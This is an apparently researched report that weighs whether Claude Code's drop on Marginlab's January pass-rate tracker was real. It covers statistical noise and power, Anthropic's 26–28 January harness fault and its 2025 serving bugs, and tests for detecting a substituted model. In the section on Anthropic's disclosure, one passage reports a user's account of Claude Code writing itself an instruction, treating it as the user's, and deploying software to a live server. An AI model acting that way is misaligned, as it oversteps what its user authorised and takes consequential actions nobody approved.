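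### Daily checking

Marginlab updated the tracker every day in January and looked at three windows each time, which made an alert by chance more likely than it would have been with a single test.

If nothing changes, the one-day test alone has a 3.2% chance of a false alarm on any given day and a 96.8% chance of none. The chance of no false alarms in twenty days is 0.968^20, or about 52%, which leaves about a 48% chance of at least one.

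The January alert came from the thirty-day window, where repeated testing is less of a problem because consecutive readings share most of their runs and so tend to be right or wrong together. Even so, a tester who checks a growing total every day for two or three weeks and stops at the first significant result will get a false alarm roughly 15% to 20% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. The author posted the tracker on Hacker News a second time when it showed a significant drop, so the discussion began when chance was more likely than usual to have contributed to the result.

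One commenter suggested a correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For three windows, the cut-off falls from 0.05 to 0.0167, and January's exact one-sided p-value of 0.019 narrowly misses it. Counting the Codex tracker's three windows as well would lower the cut-off to 0.0083, which the result would clearly miss. The correction is too harsh here because the windows overlap, and it holds Marginlab to a stricter standard for showing readers more of its data. But it shows that the result met the original cut-off by only a small margin.

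### Reusing the same tasks

The standard error of 1.93 points assumes that all 655 runs had the same chance of success, which is probably false, since some tasks are easy and others are hopeless. If Marginlab gives Claude Code the same 50 tasks every day, as Press understood it to do, the formula overstates the standard error.

Chance affects the daily score only through tasks that Claude Code sometimes passes and sometimes fails. If it always passed 29 tasks and always failed the other 21, its pass rate would be 58% every day, but the formula would still predict that daily scores typically miss that rate by 7 points.

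A more realistic case can start from the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro, about 30% of whose tasks are broken by OpenAI's estimate. Suppose 15 of Marginlab's 50 tasks are broken in such a way that Claude Code always fails them. The other 35 must then pass about 83% of the time to bring the average up to 58%. The calculation is:

- Variance per run: 0.7 × 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.099, compared with 0.2436 in the simple formula
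- Standard error over 655 runs: √(0.099 / 655), or 1.2 points, compared with 1.93

The drop of 4.1 points would then be 3.3 standard errors, and chance would produce a drop that large less than once in a thousand tries. Real tasks also differ in difficulty, which would shrink the standard error further.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, too, the rounds varied less than the simple formula predicts. In one of their set-ups, the model Devstral-2 passed 63.5% of the 500 tasks on average. The formula predicts a standard error of 2.2 points for each round, but the ten rounds varied by only 1.1. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-32B at temperature zero in the other harness, where the formula predicts 1.9 points and the rounds varied by 1.8.

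Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, names two kinds of chance variation in benchmark scores. *Prediction noise* comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and *data noise* comes from the choice of questions. Wang argues that allowing for prediction noise alone is enough only for someone who cares about that particular set of questions. Most people who read a benchmark score want to know about a model's general ability, so they need to allow for data noise as well.

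Both positions are reasonable for a tracker, depending on the question. The smaller standard error, which includes only prediction noise, is the right one for judging whether Claude Code got worse at Marginlab's 50 tasks. Judging whether it got worse at programming in general also requires considering that another 50 tasks might have shown a smaller fall or none.

### Good days and bad days

The formula also makes a false assumption that has the opposite effect, leading it to understate how much scores vary by chance. It treats every run as independent, but runs on the same day share a release of Claude Code, the state of Anthropic's servers and Marginlab's own machines. A problem that lasts an afternoon can spoil many runs at once, so fifty runs on a bad day give the tester less information than fifty runs spread over a month.

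Miller addressed a similar problem in benchmarks that ask several questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of those questions wrong. On DROP, a reading test, the standard error was 0.44 points when Miller ignored the grouping of questions by passage and 1.34 points when the calculation accounted for it.

For Marginlab, suppose the true pass rate varies from day to day, typically by 5 points in either direction. The 655 runs amount to about 13 full days, so the daily variation adds its own error to the average:

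- Variance from individual runs: 0.2436 / 655, or 0.00037
- Variance from days: 0.05² / 13.1, or 0.00019
- Combined standard error: √0.00056, or 2.4 points

The fall would then be 1.7 standard errors, which would be just significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test (p = 0.04) but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.08).

The two faults in the formula work in opposite directions, so they may largely cancel. For example, fifteen broken tasks and a daily variation of 5 points would give a standard error of 1.9 points, almost exactly the simple formula's figure. These inputs are invented, but Marginlab could replace them with real ones by measuring how widely its daily scores scatter. A typical scatter well below 7 points would mean that the task effect dominates, while one well above 7 would suggest good and bad days.

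Commenters disagreed about whether a bad day should count as luck. Press had mentioned overloaded servers as one source of random variation, and several people objected that they wanted a tracker to catch poor results under load. They were right if the purpose is to record what customers received in January, and in that case there is no reason to enlarge the standard error to account for bad days. But a claim of lasting decline does need the larger standard error, because the next month might have fewer bad days, which makes a few of them weak evidence.

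Neither adjustment accounts for the runs missing from the thirty-day window. If Marginlab lost runs at random, the result is only less precise. If it lost more runs on easy tasks than on hard ones, the pass rate would fall even if Claude Code had not changed, and a larger sample would not correct this.

### Overlapping confidence intervals

Some critics thought the graph itself showed that the result was wrong. Marginlab drew a 95% confidence interval around each pass rate, and one commenter pointed out that these intervals nearly always included the baseline. Another asked how an interval of ±14 points could reveal a difference between 58% and 50%.

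The critics were right about the daily results, but Marginlab had itself labelled the 50% reading as not significant. They were wrong to apply the same argument to the monthly result. A day with a pass rate of 54% has an interval from about 40% to 68%, which includes the 58% baseline. A month of such days can still provide good evidence of a fall, because daily errors tend to cancel when Marginlab pools the results. The interval for the thirty-day window runs from 50.1% to 57.7%, which excludes the baseline.

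Two measurements can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. Suppose two pass rates each come from 655 runs and have a standard error of 1.93 points. Each interval extends 3.8 points either way, so the intervals overlap until the pass rates are 7.6 points apart. But the difference becomes significant in a two-sided test at 5.3 points, because the two measurements are unlikely to both be off by 3.8 points in opposite directions.

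A better criticism came from a commenter who suspected that Marginlab had drawn an interval around the old value and checked whether the new value fell outside it. The old value is uncertain too, the commenter wrote, so Marginlab should calculate an interval for the difference and check whether it excludes zero. The reconstructed thresholds support the suspicion that Marginlab allowed for error in only one of the two values. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, a fall would have to reach 4.5 points to be significant in a one-sided test, or 5.3 in a two-sided one, and the reported fall was 4.1.

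### How many runs would be enough

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. The thresholds in the reconstruction, combined with an exact baseline, give the tracker this much power:

| Runs | Chance of detecting a 4-point fall | Chance of detecting a 10-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 34% |
| 250 | 33% | 93% |
| 655 | 65% | Over 99% |

The daily reading would miss a 4-point decline nine times out of ten, so a daily reading that shows no decline is almost no evidence that performance held steady. The weekly reading is good at catching large declines, but only the thirty-day reading has a reasonable chance of catching small ones.

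Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. With a one-sided cut-off of 5%, the number of runs needed to detect a 4-point fall from an exact baseline is:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.2436 / 0.04² ≈ 940

The 1.645 comes from the 5% cut-off and the 0.84 from the 80% power. At 50 runs a day, Marginlab would need 19 days. At its January rate, which was lower because many runs were missing, it would need about 32 days, slightly more than its longest window. If it had to estimate the baseline from an equal number of runs, it would need about 1,900 runs in each sample.

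Low power also makes alerts likely to overstate a small decline. If Claude Code had really declined by 2 points, the thirty-day test would detect it only about a quarter of the time, when bad luck pushed the measured fall above 3.3 points. The measured fall in those alerts would average about 4.4 points. A result of 4.1 is therefore what one would expect from a small decline combined with some bad luck.

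Press proposed a much larger test of 300 tasks, each run five or ten times a day, for a total of 1,500 or 3,000 daily runs. By the method in the reconstruction, this would lower the threshold for a single day from 14.0 points to 2.1 or 1.5, so Marginlab could have detected a 4-point drop in one day. Spreading the runs over the day would also show whether Claude Code did worse at busy hours.

Cost is the obstacle to running either version. At the author's estimate of $2 to $3 a run through the API, the smaller version would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day, and the larger one $6,000 to $9,000. Thirty days of the smaller version would cost at least $90,000. Some commenters suggested that Anthropic could donate the credits, but one replied that people would then accuse Anthropic of buying the result.

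Running each task more times makes a score less noisy, but adding tasks also makes it more representative. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Answering each question twice removes a third of the variance in the score, and answering it four times removes half. Repeats can remove at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. That limit does not matter for tracking changes on a fixed set of tasks, so Marginlab would gain about as much from running its 50 tasks 30 times each as from running 300 tasks five times each. The larger set would make the result a better guide to performance on programming in general.

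If Marginlab used the same 50 tasks throughout, it had run about 13 trials per task by 29 January, which is enough by the standards of other benchmarks. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to compare coding agents, notes that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials per task and that another benchmark, DeepSWE, uses four. But Marginlab spread its trials over three weeks, so a fault that lasts two days may affect only two of the 13.

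Five trials are also too few to detect small differences. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine rounds of all 500 tasks for each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. They estimate that a reliable comparison would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent, given the differences they observed.

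Marginlab could improve its test without any more runs by comparing scores question by question instead of comparing two overall averages. Miller recommends this because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between questions. Wang combined it with averaging several answers to each question. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, the ordinary method could distinguish two models only if their scores differed by at least 11 points, while Wang's method needed a difference of only 2 to 4 points.

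To do this, Marginlab would record how often Claude Code normally passes each of the 50 tasks and compare later runs of each task with that rate. In the example with 15 broken tasks, detecting a 4-point fall would then take around 400 runs, or eight full days of testing, instead of 940. Marginlab would still need enough early runs to establish each task's normal pass rate.

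## Did the Claude Code fault of 26 to 28 January cause the drop?

The fault can explain part of the drop, but probably less than half of it. Claude Code's pass rate was already below the baseline before 26 January, and the fault affected at most three of the 22 days that Marginlab had tracked. But the result only narrowly crossed the significance threshold, so the fault may have triggered the alert.

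### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's explanation came in two comments from Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team. In the discussion on frontpage, Shihipar wrote that the team had fixed "a Claude Code harness issue". It began on 26 January, and the team rolled it back on 28 January, "as soon as we found it".

Shihipar did not explain what the fault did, how many users it affected or how much it lowered the quality of Claude Code's work. Several people asked for details, including isaacdl, who asked what a "harness issue" was. Another user, airstrike, guessed that it involved the agent's loop and its use of tools. sixhobbits described two cases in which Claude Code had written itself an instruction and treated it as the user's, and in one of them it then deployed software to a live server. sixhobbits asked whether the fault was responsible, but Anthropic did not answer.

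In the second comment, Shihipar told hu3 that Anthropic had internal tests for degradation, but that harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for such varied work. He said the team had since "added some evals to catch this one in particular". The existing tests had therefore missed the fault, and it probably affected the agent's behaviour rather than just the display, though the comment is only a small clue.

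Anthropic's release notes do not identify the fault either. They list no release on 26 January. The nearest is version 2.1.20, dated 27 January, the only release between 23 and 28 January. A difference in time zones could explain the extra day. Versions 2.1.21 and 2.1.22 followed on 28 January, but their notes do not mention a rollback.

Anthropic might also have introduced the fault without releasing a new version. A later note mentions GrowthBook, a service that lets companies switch features on and off remotely. But Shihipar told users to update Claude Code, which suggests the fix came in a new version.

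Anthropic's official release notes are incomplete. The site NewReleases copied the notes for version 2.1.20 within a day of publication, and its copy lists a change to how messages between agents are displayed. The official list now omits that change. It also skips some version numbers, including 2.1.24.

Anthropic's status page has notices from the same days, but none about the harness. *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) covers about 20 minutes of failed requests on 28 January, and a second notice covers the errors' return for half an hour that afternoon (UTC). *Degraded performance on Claude Console* (2026) covers a slow website for developers on 27 January.

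The page does sometimes cover declines in answer quality and faulty releases. A notice from August 2025, which c3.la copied, warned of "lower intelligence" and trouble with tools in Claude Code. Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026) preserves another, from April 2026, about a Claude Code release that crashed when users resumed a session. Anthropic could have posted the January fault there, so we can infer little from its absence about how serious the fault was. Anthropic gave a much fuller account of its harness changes that spring, although LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised the company for taking seven weeks to do so.

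### The shortfall by date

Marginlab's figures put a rough limit on how much damage the fault could have done. The split below follows from the falls Marginlab reported for the seven-day and thirty-day windows, though it did not publish the split itself.

| Period | Runs | Passes | Expected passes at 58% | Shortfall | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last seven days | 405 | 220 | 235 | 15 | 54.3% |
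| Last seven days | 250 | 133 | 145 | 12 | 53.2% |
| Whole series | 655 | 353 | 380 | 27 | 53.9% |

More than half of the shortfall comes from the earlier runs, which took place before the fault. Their pass rate was 3.7 points below the baseline. That is not significant, since chance would produce a fall at least as large about 7% of the time even if the baseline were known exactly. But the pass rate in the last week was only 1.1 points lower than in the earlier period, and the standard error of that difference is about 4 points. The data therefore do not clearly show that anything changed in the week of the fault.

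The fault could have affected at most about 150 runs, 50 on each of three days. To account for all 27 missing passes, it would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by 18 points, from 58% to 40%. A harness can make that much difference, since CAIS found that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus-2. But the weekly figure makes such a large fall very unlikely here. All three days are in the seven-day window, so 27 missing passes would have lowered the weekly pass rate to about 47% if the other 100 runs that week had gone as expected. To reach the reported weekly rate, those 100 runs would have needed 73 passes instead of the expected 58, which would happen by chance less than one time in 500.

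A more realistic estimate depends on how Claude Code performed on the unaffected days of that week:

- If it passed 58% of those runs, the fault cost 12 passes, a fall of 8 points on the affected days.
- If it passed 54.3%, as it had earlier in the month, the fault cost only about three.

The fault would then explain between a tenth and just under half of the shortfall. It could still have caused the alert. Six more passes would have prevented the alert, and a fault that lowered the pass rate by 4 points over 150 runs would have meant six fewer passes.

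The number of affected runs may also be much lower than 150. Two days' worth of runs are missing from the seven-day window, and some may be from the days of the fault. Marginlab may also have run its 26 January tests before the fault began, or its 28 January tests after the rollback. If the latest daily reading came from 29 January, its four missing passes came after the rollback, which would leave eight for the rest of the week.

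Rounding has little effect on these estimates. Marginlab gave the falls to one decimal place, so each shortfall is known to within about one pass. If the 58% is also rounded, the number of passes could be off by about three, but the shortfalls would barely change.

The unknown origin of the baseline matters far more. If Claude Code's normal pass rate was really 54.3%, there was no decline before the last week to explain. Some evidence suggests that the 58% baseline was too high. CAIS found that Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, against 51.4% for Opus 4.5 in the same harness. Yet Brown, who sells access to AI models, put the normal pass rate of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 at only about 54% in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*. It would be odd for the older model to pass 58% of the same tasks. But Brown may have used different tasks from Marginlab's, so the comparison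 is weak.

### Other changes to Claude Code in January

Marginlab always used the latest release, as qwesr123 explained, so the product it was testing kept changing. Anthropic's notes list 14 releases between 17 and 29 January. Most of the entries concern the display, crashes or memory use, but a few could have affected whether the agent finished a task.

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
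| 20 January | 2.1.14 | Fixed a fault that blocked users when the context was about 65% full, instead of about 98% |
| 22 January | 2.1.16 | Added a new system for managing the steps of a task |
| 28 January | 2.1.21 | Stopped Claude Code from summarising long conversations too early with some models; encouraged Claude to use its file tools instead of general commands |
| 29 January | 2.1.23 | Fixed searches that ran out of time and returned nothing, with no error message |

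The repairs matter as much as the additions because each one fixed a fault in earlier releases. The context fault could have cut off long tasks during the first part of Marginlab's series. The search fault could have misled the agent more subtly, since an agent that searches for a function and gets an empty result may conclude that the function does not exist and write a second one.

Anthropic did not say when either fault began. The faults can help explain the fall only if they began after Marginlab measured its baseline. If they were present earlier, they would have lowered the baseline too, and fixing them should have raised the score. Nobody has published a measurement of either fault's effect on the pass rate.

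The same reasoning applies to the complaint that version 2.0.76 was worse than 2.0.62. By 17 January, Claude Code had reached version 2.1.10, so most of the January runs used neither. A decline that began with 2.0.76 and continued into later versions would show up on the graph only if the 58% came from a release before 2.0.76.

The change to plan mode is a less likely cause of the drop than the discussion suggested. xnorswap based the objection on work in a codebase of more than two million lines, and neither side reported testing the change on tasks like Marginlab's. Plan mode normally waits for a person to approve the plan, so an unattended test probably wouldn't use it. Anthropic's notes for 17 to 29 January do not mention the change, so its date is uncertain.

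Some users had noticed problems before the fault that Shihipar described. vmg12 insisted that the trouble began before 26 January, with Claude Code making large "improvements" to plans. jonaustin reported that the 2.1 versions often froze completely and had to be shut down by force. A frozen run might count as a failure or drop out of the results, so freezes could have contributed to both the lower pass rate and the missing runs.

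Server errors could also have lowered the score. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) describes about two hours of increased errors on 12 and 13 January, when mismatched settings sent too much traffic to some servers. Anthropic also reported errors with Opus 4.5 on 25 January, the day before the Claude Code fault began. Whether these incidents affected the score depends on when Marginlab ran its tests and how it treated failed requests.

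### Codex as a control

Marginlab's Codex tracker is a partial control, because Codex's score should stay level if the cause is specific to Claude Code. The tracker's result counts against a fault in the shared tasks or grading. It cannot show whether Anthropic had broken its harness, had a server fault or was serving a weaker model, because Codex should stay level in all three cases.

The Codex test is limited even as a check on Marginlab's equipment. If it had the same number of runs as the Claude Code test and a similar baseline, it would miss a real 4-point fall about 35% of the time. A shared fault could also affect the two agents differently. For example, a time limit that was too short would mostly lower the slower agent's score.

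The difference between the two results also may not be statistically significant, even though Claude Code's result was significant and Codex's was not. Suppose both trackers had 655 runs and a baseline of 58% with no sampling error. The standard error of the difference between the two falls would be 1.93 × √2, or 2.7 points. If Codex had not moved at all, the difference would be 4.1 points, or 1.5 standard errors. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance 13% of the time.

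Codex could also have fallen by 3 points, nearly as much as Claude Code, without triggering an alert. Its pass rates would show whether it did, but the people who discussed the result did not quote them. wendgeabos linked to the Codex tracker and wrote only that Codex was "doing better".

### After the rollback

If the fault had caused most of the drop, the score should have recovered after 28 January. Nobody seems to have recorded Marginlab's readings for the following week, so it is unclear whether the score did. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and Marginlab's policy was to test the newest model, so the Opus 4.5 series had only about a week left after the fault ended.

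The week after the fault, from 29 January to 4 February, was too short to show reliably whether the pass rate had recovered. Marginlab could have completed at most 350 runs in that time. If the true pass rate had risen from 53.9% back to 58%, a one-sided comparison of those runs with the earlier 655 would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting the rise. At January's actual rate of about 30 runs a day, the chance would have been closer to 25%.

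The thirty-day reading would have been especially misleading, because it would still have included all the January runs. Even if Claude Code had passed 58% of 350 new runs, exactly the baseline rate, the average would have risen only to 55.3%. With so many runs, that 2.7-point gap would have been right at the threshold for another alert. A reader who checked the tracker on 4 February might have concluded that the decline was continuing, although it had ended a week earlier.

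A clear recovery would not have proved that the rollback caused it, either. Anthropic released several more versions of Claude Code that week, and on 4 February it reworded the system prompt to steer Claude towards its dedicated tools. There were also more server problems. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) describes ten minutes of errors on 1 February, and Anthropic reported another two and a half hours on 3 February.

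### Holding the harness fixed

To separate the possible causes, a tester could run the same tasks on the same days in three set-ups. The first would use the latest Claude Code, and the second would use a fixed older version, such as 2.1.19 from 23 January. The third would call Opus 4.5 directly through the API, using a simple harness, such as Terminus-2, that the tester keeps the same throughout.

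| Latest Claude Code | Fixed older version | Direct API calls | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | A new release of Claude Code |
| Falls | Falls | Steady | A remote change to Claude Code |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The model or the serving stack |

The tester should pay for all three set-ups through the API, so that any difference in service between subscribers and API customers does not affect the comparison. If scores fell on all three, the tester would also need to rule out a fault in the tasks or grading, and Codex could help with that.

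The second pattern has another possible cause. A commenter on Hacker News suggested that Claude Code might do fewer searches when the servers respond slowly, to finish sooner. An old version could then get worse without any change to its code or the model. Recording response times and the number of searches in each run would help detect this.

The tester could still test for the fault weeks later, because Anthropic lets users install older versions. During the April 2026 incident, it told them how to go back from 2.1.120 to 2.1.119. The tester could compare 2.1.19 with 2.1.20 and collect far more than 150 runs with the version most likely to contain the January fault.

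It would take about 470 runs of each version to detect an 8-point difference, the larger of the two estimates above, with 80% power in a one-sided test. At the $2 to $3 a run that Marginlab's author estimated, the runs would cost between $1,900 and $2,800 in total. Comparing the results task by task would reduce the number of runs needed. The test would work only if the fault was part of version 2.1.20, because reinstalling an old release would not restore a setting that Anthropic had changed remotely. Anthropic would also have to still offer Opus 4.5. On 4 March it removed two older models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, from the version of Claude Code that uses its own API.

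## Was Anthropic serving a weaker model?

There is no good evidence that Anthropic deliberately served a weaker model in January, but Marginlab's data could not have ruled it out. The Claude Code fault that Anthropic admitted probably explains less than half of the shortfall, so a cause on Anthropic's servers remains possible. Server faults had made Claude's answers worse a few months earlier. Researchers have developed ways to detect a substituted model from outside, but most need information that Anthropic does not release.

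### Three versions of the accusation

People who accused Anthropic of serving a weaker model could have meant any of three things, each of which would leave different evidence: Anthropic had swapped or compressed the weights, it had reduced the model's thinking, or something had gone wrong in the serving stack.

New or compressed weights change every token's probabilities, so Claude's answers should differ on any subject and in any harness. The best evidence would be answers saved in November that don't resemble what the same prompts produce now.

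Besides lowering token use, a cut in thinking should hurt hard tasks most and hardly change the answers to simple questions.

A serving fault should affect only some servers, and it should start and stop on dates when those servers were changed. It might also cause errors that are otherwise rare, such as stray characters in the middle of a program.

Nobody can tell from a pass rate alone which of these causes lowered it. A score of 58% would fall to about 54% if a compressed model were slightly worse at everything, if shorter thinking made the agent fail four hard tasks in every hundred that it would otherwise have passed, or if a serving fault made 7% of runs fail and didn't affect the rest (0.93 × 58 = 53.9).

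### The faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In late summer 2025, three unrelated faults in this system degraded some of Claude's answers. The table combines dates from Anthropic's status page with those in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, a report on Anthropic's 17 September postmortem.

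| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| TPU servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks in late August and early September |

The routing fault involved the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A provider can set up different servers for different window sizes, and Anthropic's software sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic called the share small but acknowledged that the effect grew from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

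Such a fault can do more harm to a coding agent than to a chatbot, because an agent may send 30 requests in a single run. If each request had an independent 16% chance of being misrouted, 99.5% of runs would include at least one bad reply. Even a 1% chance would affect 26% of runs. If the router instead kept each session on one server, 16% of sessions would get only bad replies and the rest would get none. Users could then give opposite but accurate accounts of whether Claude had got worse.

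The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on the Claude API's TPU servers, which caused an error during token generation. Some answers contained odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. One bad token can affect the text after it, because the model treats it as part of the text it is continuing. The dates and Opus models match those of the botched upgrade Anthropic reported at the end of August, so this was probably the same incident.

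The compiler bug affected the choice of Claude's next token. Before that choice, the serving stack can narrow the model's vocabulary to the most likely candidates, a step called *top-k*. Ranking the whole vocabulary every time is slow, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method. XLA, Google's compiler, translates such a program into instructions for TPUs, but a hidden bug made the translation faulty, and top-k sometimes dropped the most likely token.

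Google engineers call this kind of failure a silent miscompilation: the program finishes without reporting an error, but its numbers are wrong. In *XLA from the Trenches*, Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's case and describe a different top-k bug that they found. Their program arranged a list of 1,024 numbers in 8 rows of 128 and searched for the largest. To recover an item's place in the original list, it should have multiplied the row number by 128 and added the column number. Instead, it multiplied the column number by 8 and added the row number, so for the item in row 2, column 5, it returned 42 instead of 261. If the list had held the scores of a model's tokens, the model would have written the wrong word.

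### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic's internal checks missed the faults, and the company found them only after many users complained. InfoQ quotes Anthropic's explanation that each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports were confusing and had no obvious common cause.

An average score also hides faults that affect few requests. If a fault ruined 2% of the answers in an evaluation, a score of 58% would fall to 56.8%. On a test of a few hundred questions, chance alone often causes a bigger change. The score would not fall at all if the evaluation ran only on healthy servers.

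Mike Hearn, a commenter whom InfoQ quotes, was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of a program one at a time. He wrote that Anthropic's test for the compiler bug merely printed the output and that its planned remedies relied mainly on more evaluations. The criticism is fair, but more unit tests might not have been enough. Google's suite for XLA has about 200,000 test cases, and one pass involves well over a million executions. Cano and colleagues explain that silent miscompilations still escape because the compiler can combine operations, data shapes and settings in far too many ways to test.

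Looking for such a bug can also make it disappear. The compiler merges many operations into one block to save time, and an engineer who splits the block to inspect the intermediate values changes the compiled program. Cano and colleagues have still fixed more than 142 bugs in XLA, most of them silent miscompilations. With that many hidden errors in one compiler, it would not be surprising for a model's answers to get worse by accident.

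Users' complaints exposed the faults but were a noisy signal. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI releases, found that talk of declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after the release of Claude 4.1, and linked the rise to a fault Anthropic had acknowledged. It also found anger about new weekly usage limits, which gave people a separate reason to complain.

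Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, in more places, and better tools for investigating users' reports. Its tests still did not detect the harness fault of January 2026.

### Anthropic's denial and its incentives

Anthropic denied deliberate downgrading twice that September. On 9 September, it wrote on its status page that "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors". In the postmortem eight days later, it gave a narrower list of reasons: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

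Critics on Hacker News saw the postmortem's list of reasons as a loophole. One wrote that the sentence could only mean that Anthropic did reduce quality for other reasons, and that a real denial would have ended after the fifth word. Another suspected that Anthropic was reducing quality to slow its spending. A third pointed out that the promise covered the quality of the model but not of the results.

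The critics overlooked the status page, whose phrase "or other factors" covers cost as well as demand. The two statements still leave smaller gaps. If Anthropic compressed a model and saw no change in its own tests, it could honestly say it had not degraded anything. Neither statement clearly covers thinking time, and Anthropic did lower Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026. Both statements also predate Opus 4.5 by more than two months.

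Anthropic had a financial motive to serve a weaker model, since its margins were below its earlier goal. Compressing the weights would make every request cheaper to serve. Having the model think less would save money on subscriptions, which have a fixed price, but would reduce revenue from the API, where Anthropic charges by the token. Marginlab tested on a subscription, so either change would have saved Anthropic money on Marginlab's runs.

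Secretly serving a weaker model would also have carried considerable risks. One commenter thought it would be foolish for Anthropic to make its product noticeably worse while competing closely with one or two similar ones. The engineers who run the servers would also have to keep the secret. And Anthropic was already saving computing power more honestly, through the weekly limits that had angered Reddit users. It could have done both, but its acceptance of a public backlash over the limits suggests it was at least willing to ration openly.

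Some commenters vouched for the sincerity of Anthropic's staff. A former senior executive at another large technology company replied that good people can end up running a system that does wrong without anyone intending it. That seems a more realistic worry than a conspiracy. A team under pressure to cut costs could approve a series of small savings that each looked harmless in testing.

### Why answers change when servers are busy

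Several commenters argued that models get worse under load even if nobody intends it. Load can change a model's answers, but that does not mean they get worse on average.

The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. The total therefore depends on the order of addition. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs so many additions that small differences still arise.

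The number of other customers can affect that order, because a server may divide up the sums differently for a large batch of requests than for a small one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 analysis of this effect by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Most of the software involved gives the same result every time for the same batch, but customers can't control whose requests share a batch with theirs. Two identical requests may also go to different chips.

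Chauvin and colleagues saw the effect when they repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks. The probabilities of its possible replies fluctuated slightly around a steady average. Cai and colleagues ran 100 prompts through two open models on their own machines and through several commercial services, always choosing the most likely token. The commercial outputs never exactly matched those from their own machines.

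Rounding errors are no more likely to lead to a bad token than a good one, so they can make a run succeed as well as fail. At normal settings, they also have far less effect than the deliberate randomness in how tokens are chosen. The earlier estimates of how much Marginlab's score varies by chance already include both effects. Load could lower the average only in some other way, such as through faulty code, timeouts or a switch to a cheaper model.

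### How outsiders can test for substitution

Benchmarks are a poor way to detect compression. Cai and colleagues compared several open models with versions compressed by rounding their weights to 8 bits. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.2% to the original's 29.6%. Compression hurt the much smaller Llama-3-8B more, lowering its score on a mathematics test by five points. Asking the models directly didn't help either, because they gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time.

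A more sensitive approach compares the text of the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent 25 prompts to a service and to a trusted copy of the same model, and collected about ten answers to each prompt from both. They then took pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same token. If the service runs the same model as the trusted copy, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other as much as two answers from the same source resemble each other. The test measures the difference as:

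(similarity within the service's answers) + (similarity within the trusted answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two)

The result is close to zero when the models match and larger when they differ. To check whether the result could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates it each time.

The test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. When Gao and colleagues applied it to commercial services in the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 differed from the Llama weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Hosting companies do not always serve exactly what customers expect, although Cai and colleagues caution that differences in serving software can also trigger the test. They also found that when a provider sent only 20% of requests to a compressed model, the test flagged the provider no more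 often than chance would.

*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a newer test that is better at detecting mixtures. An auditor uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how unlikely each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which can make a whole batch of answers more or less likely, so the auditor first adjusts for the batch as a whole, then counts the individual answers that still look very unlikely. With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* reports at least 69% power to detect substitution in 10% of requests in 13 of 16 experimental settings, and false alarms in no more than 6.9% of audits of any honest service. In one experimental setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, the test detected nothing even with 400 requests. The test also accepts some differences in numerical precision as legitimate, so it is not designed to catch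 mild compression.

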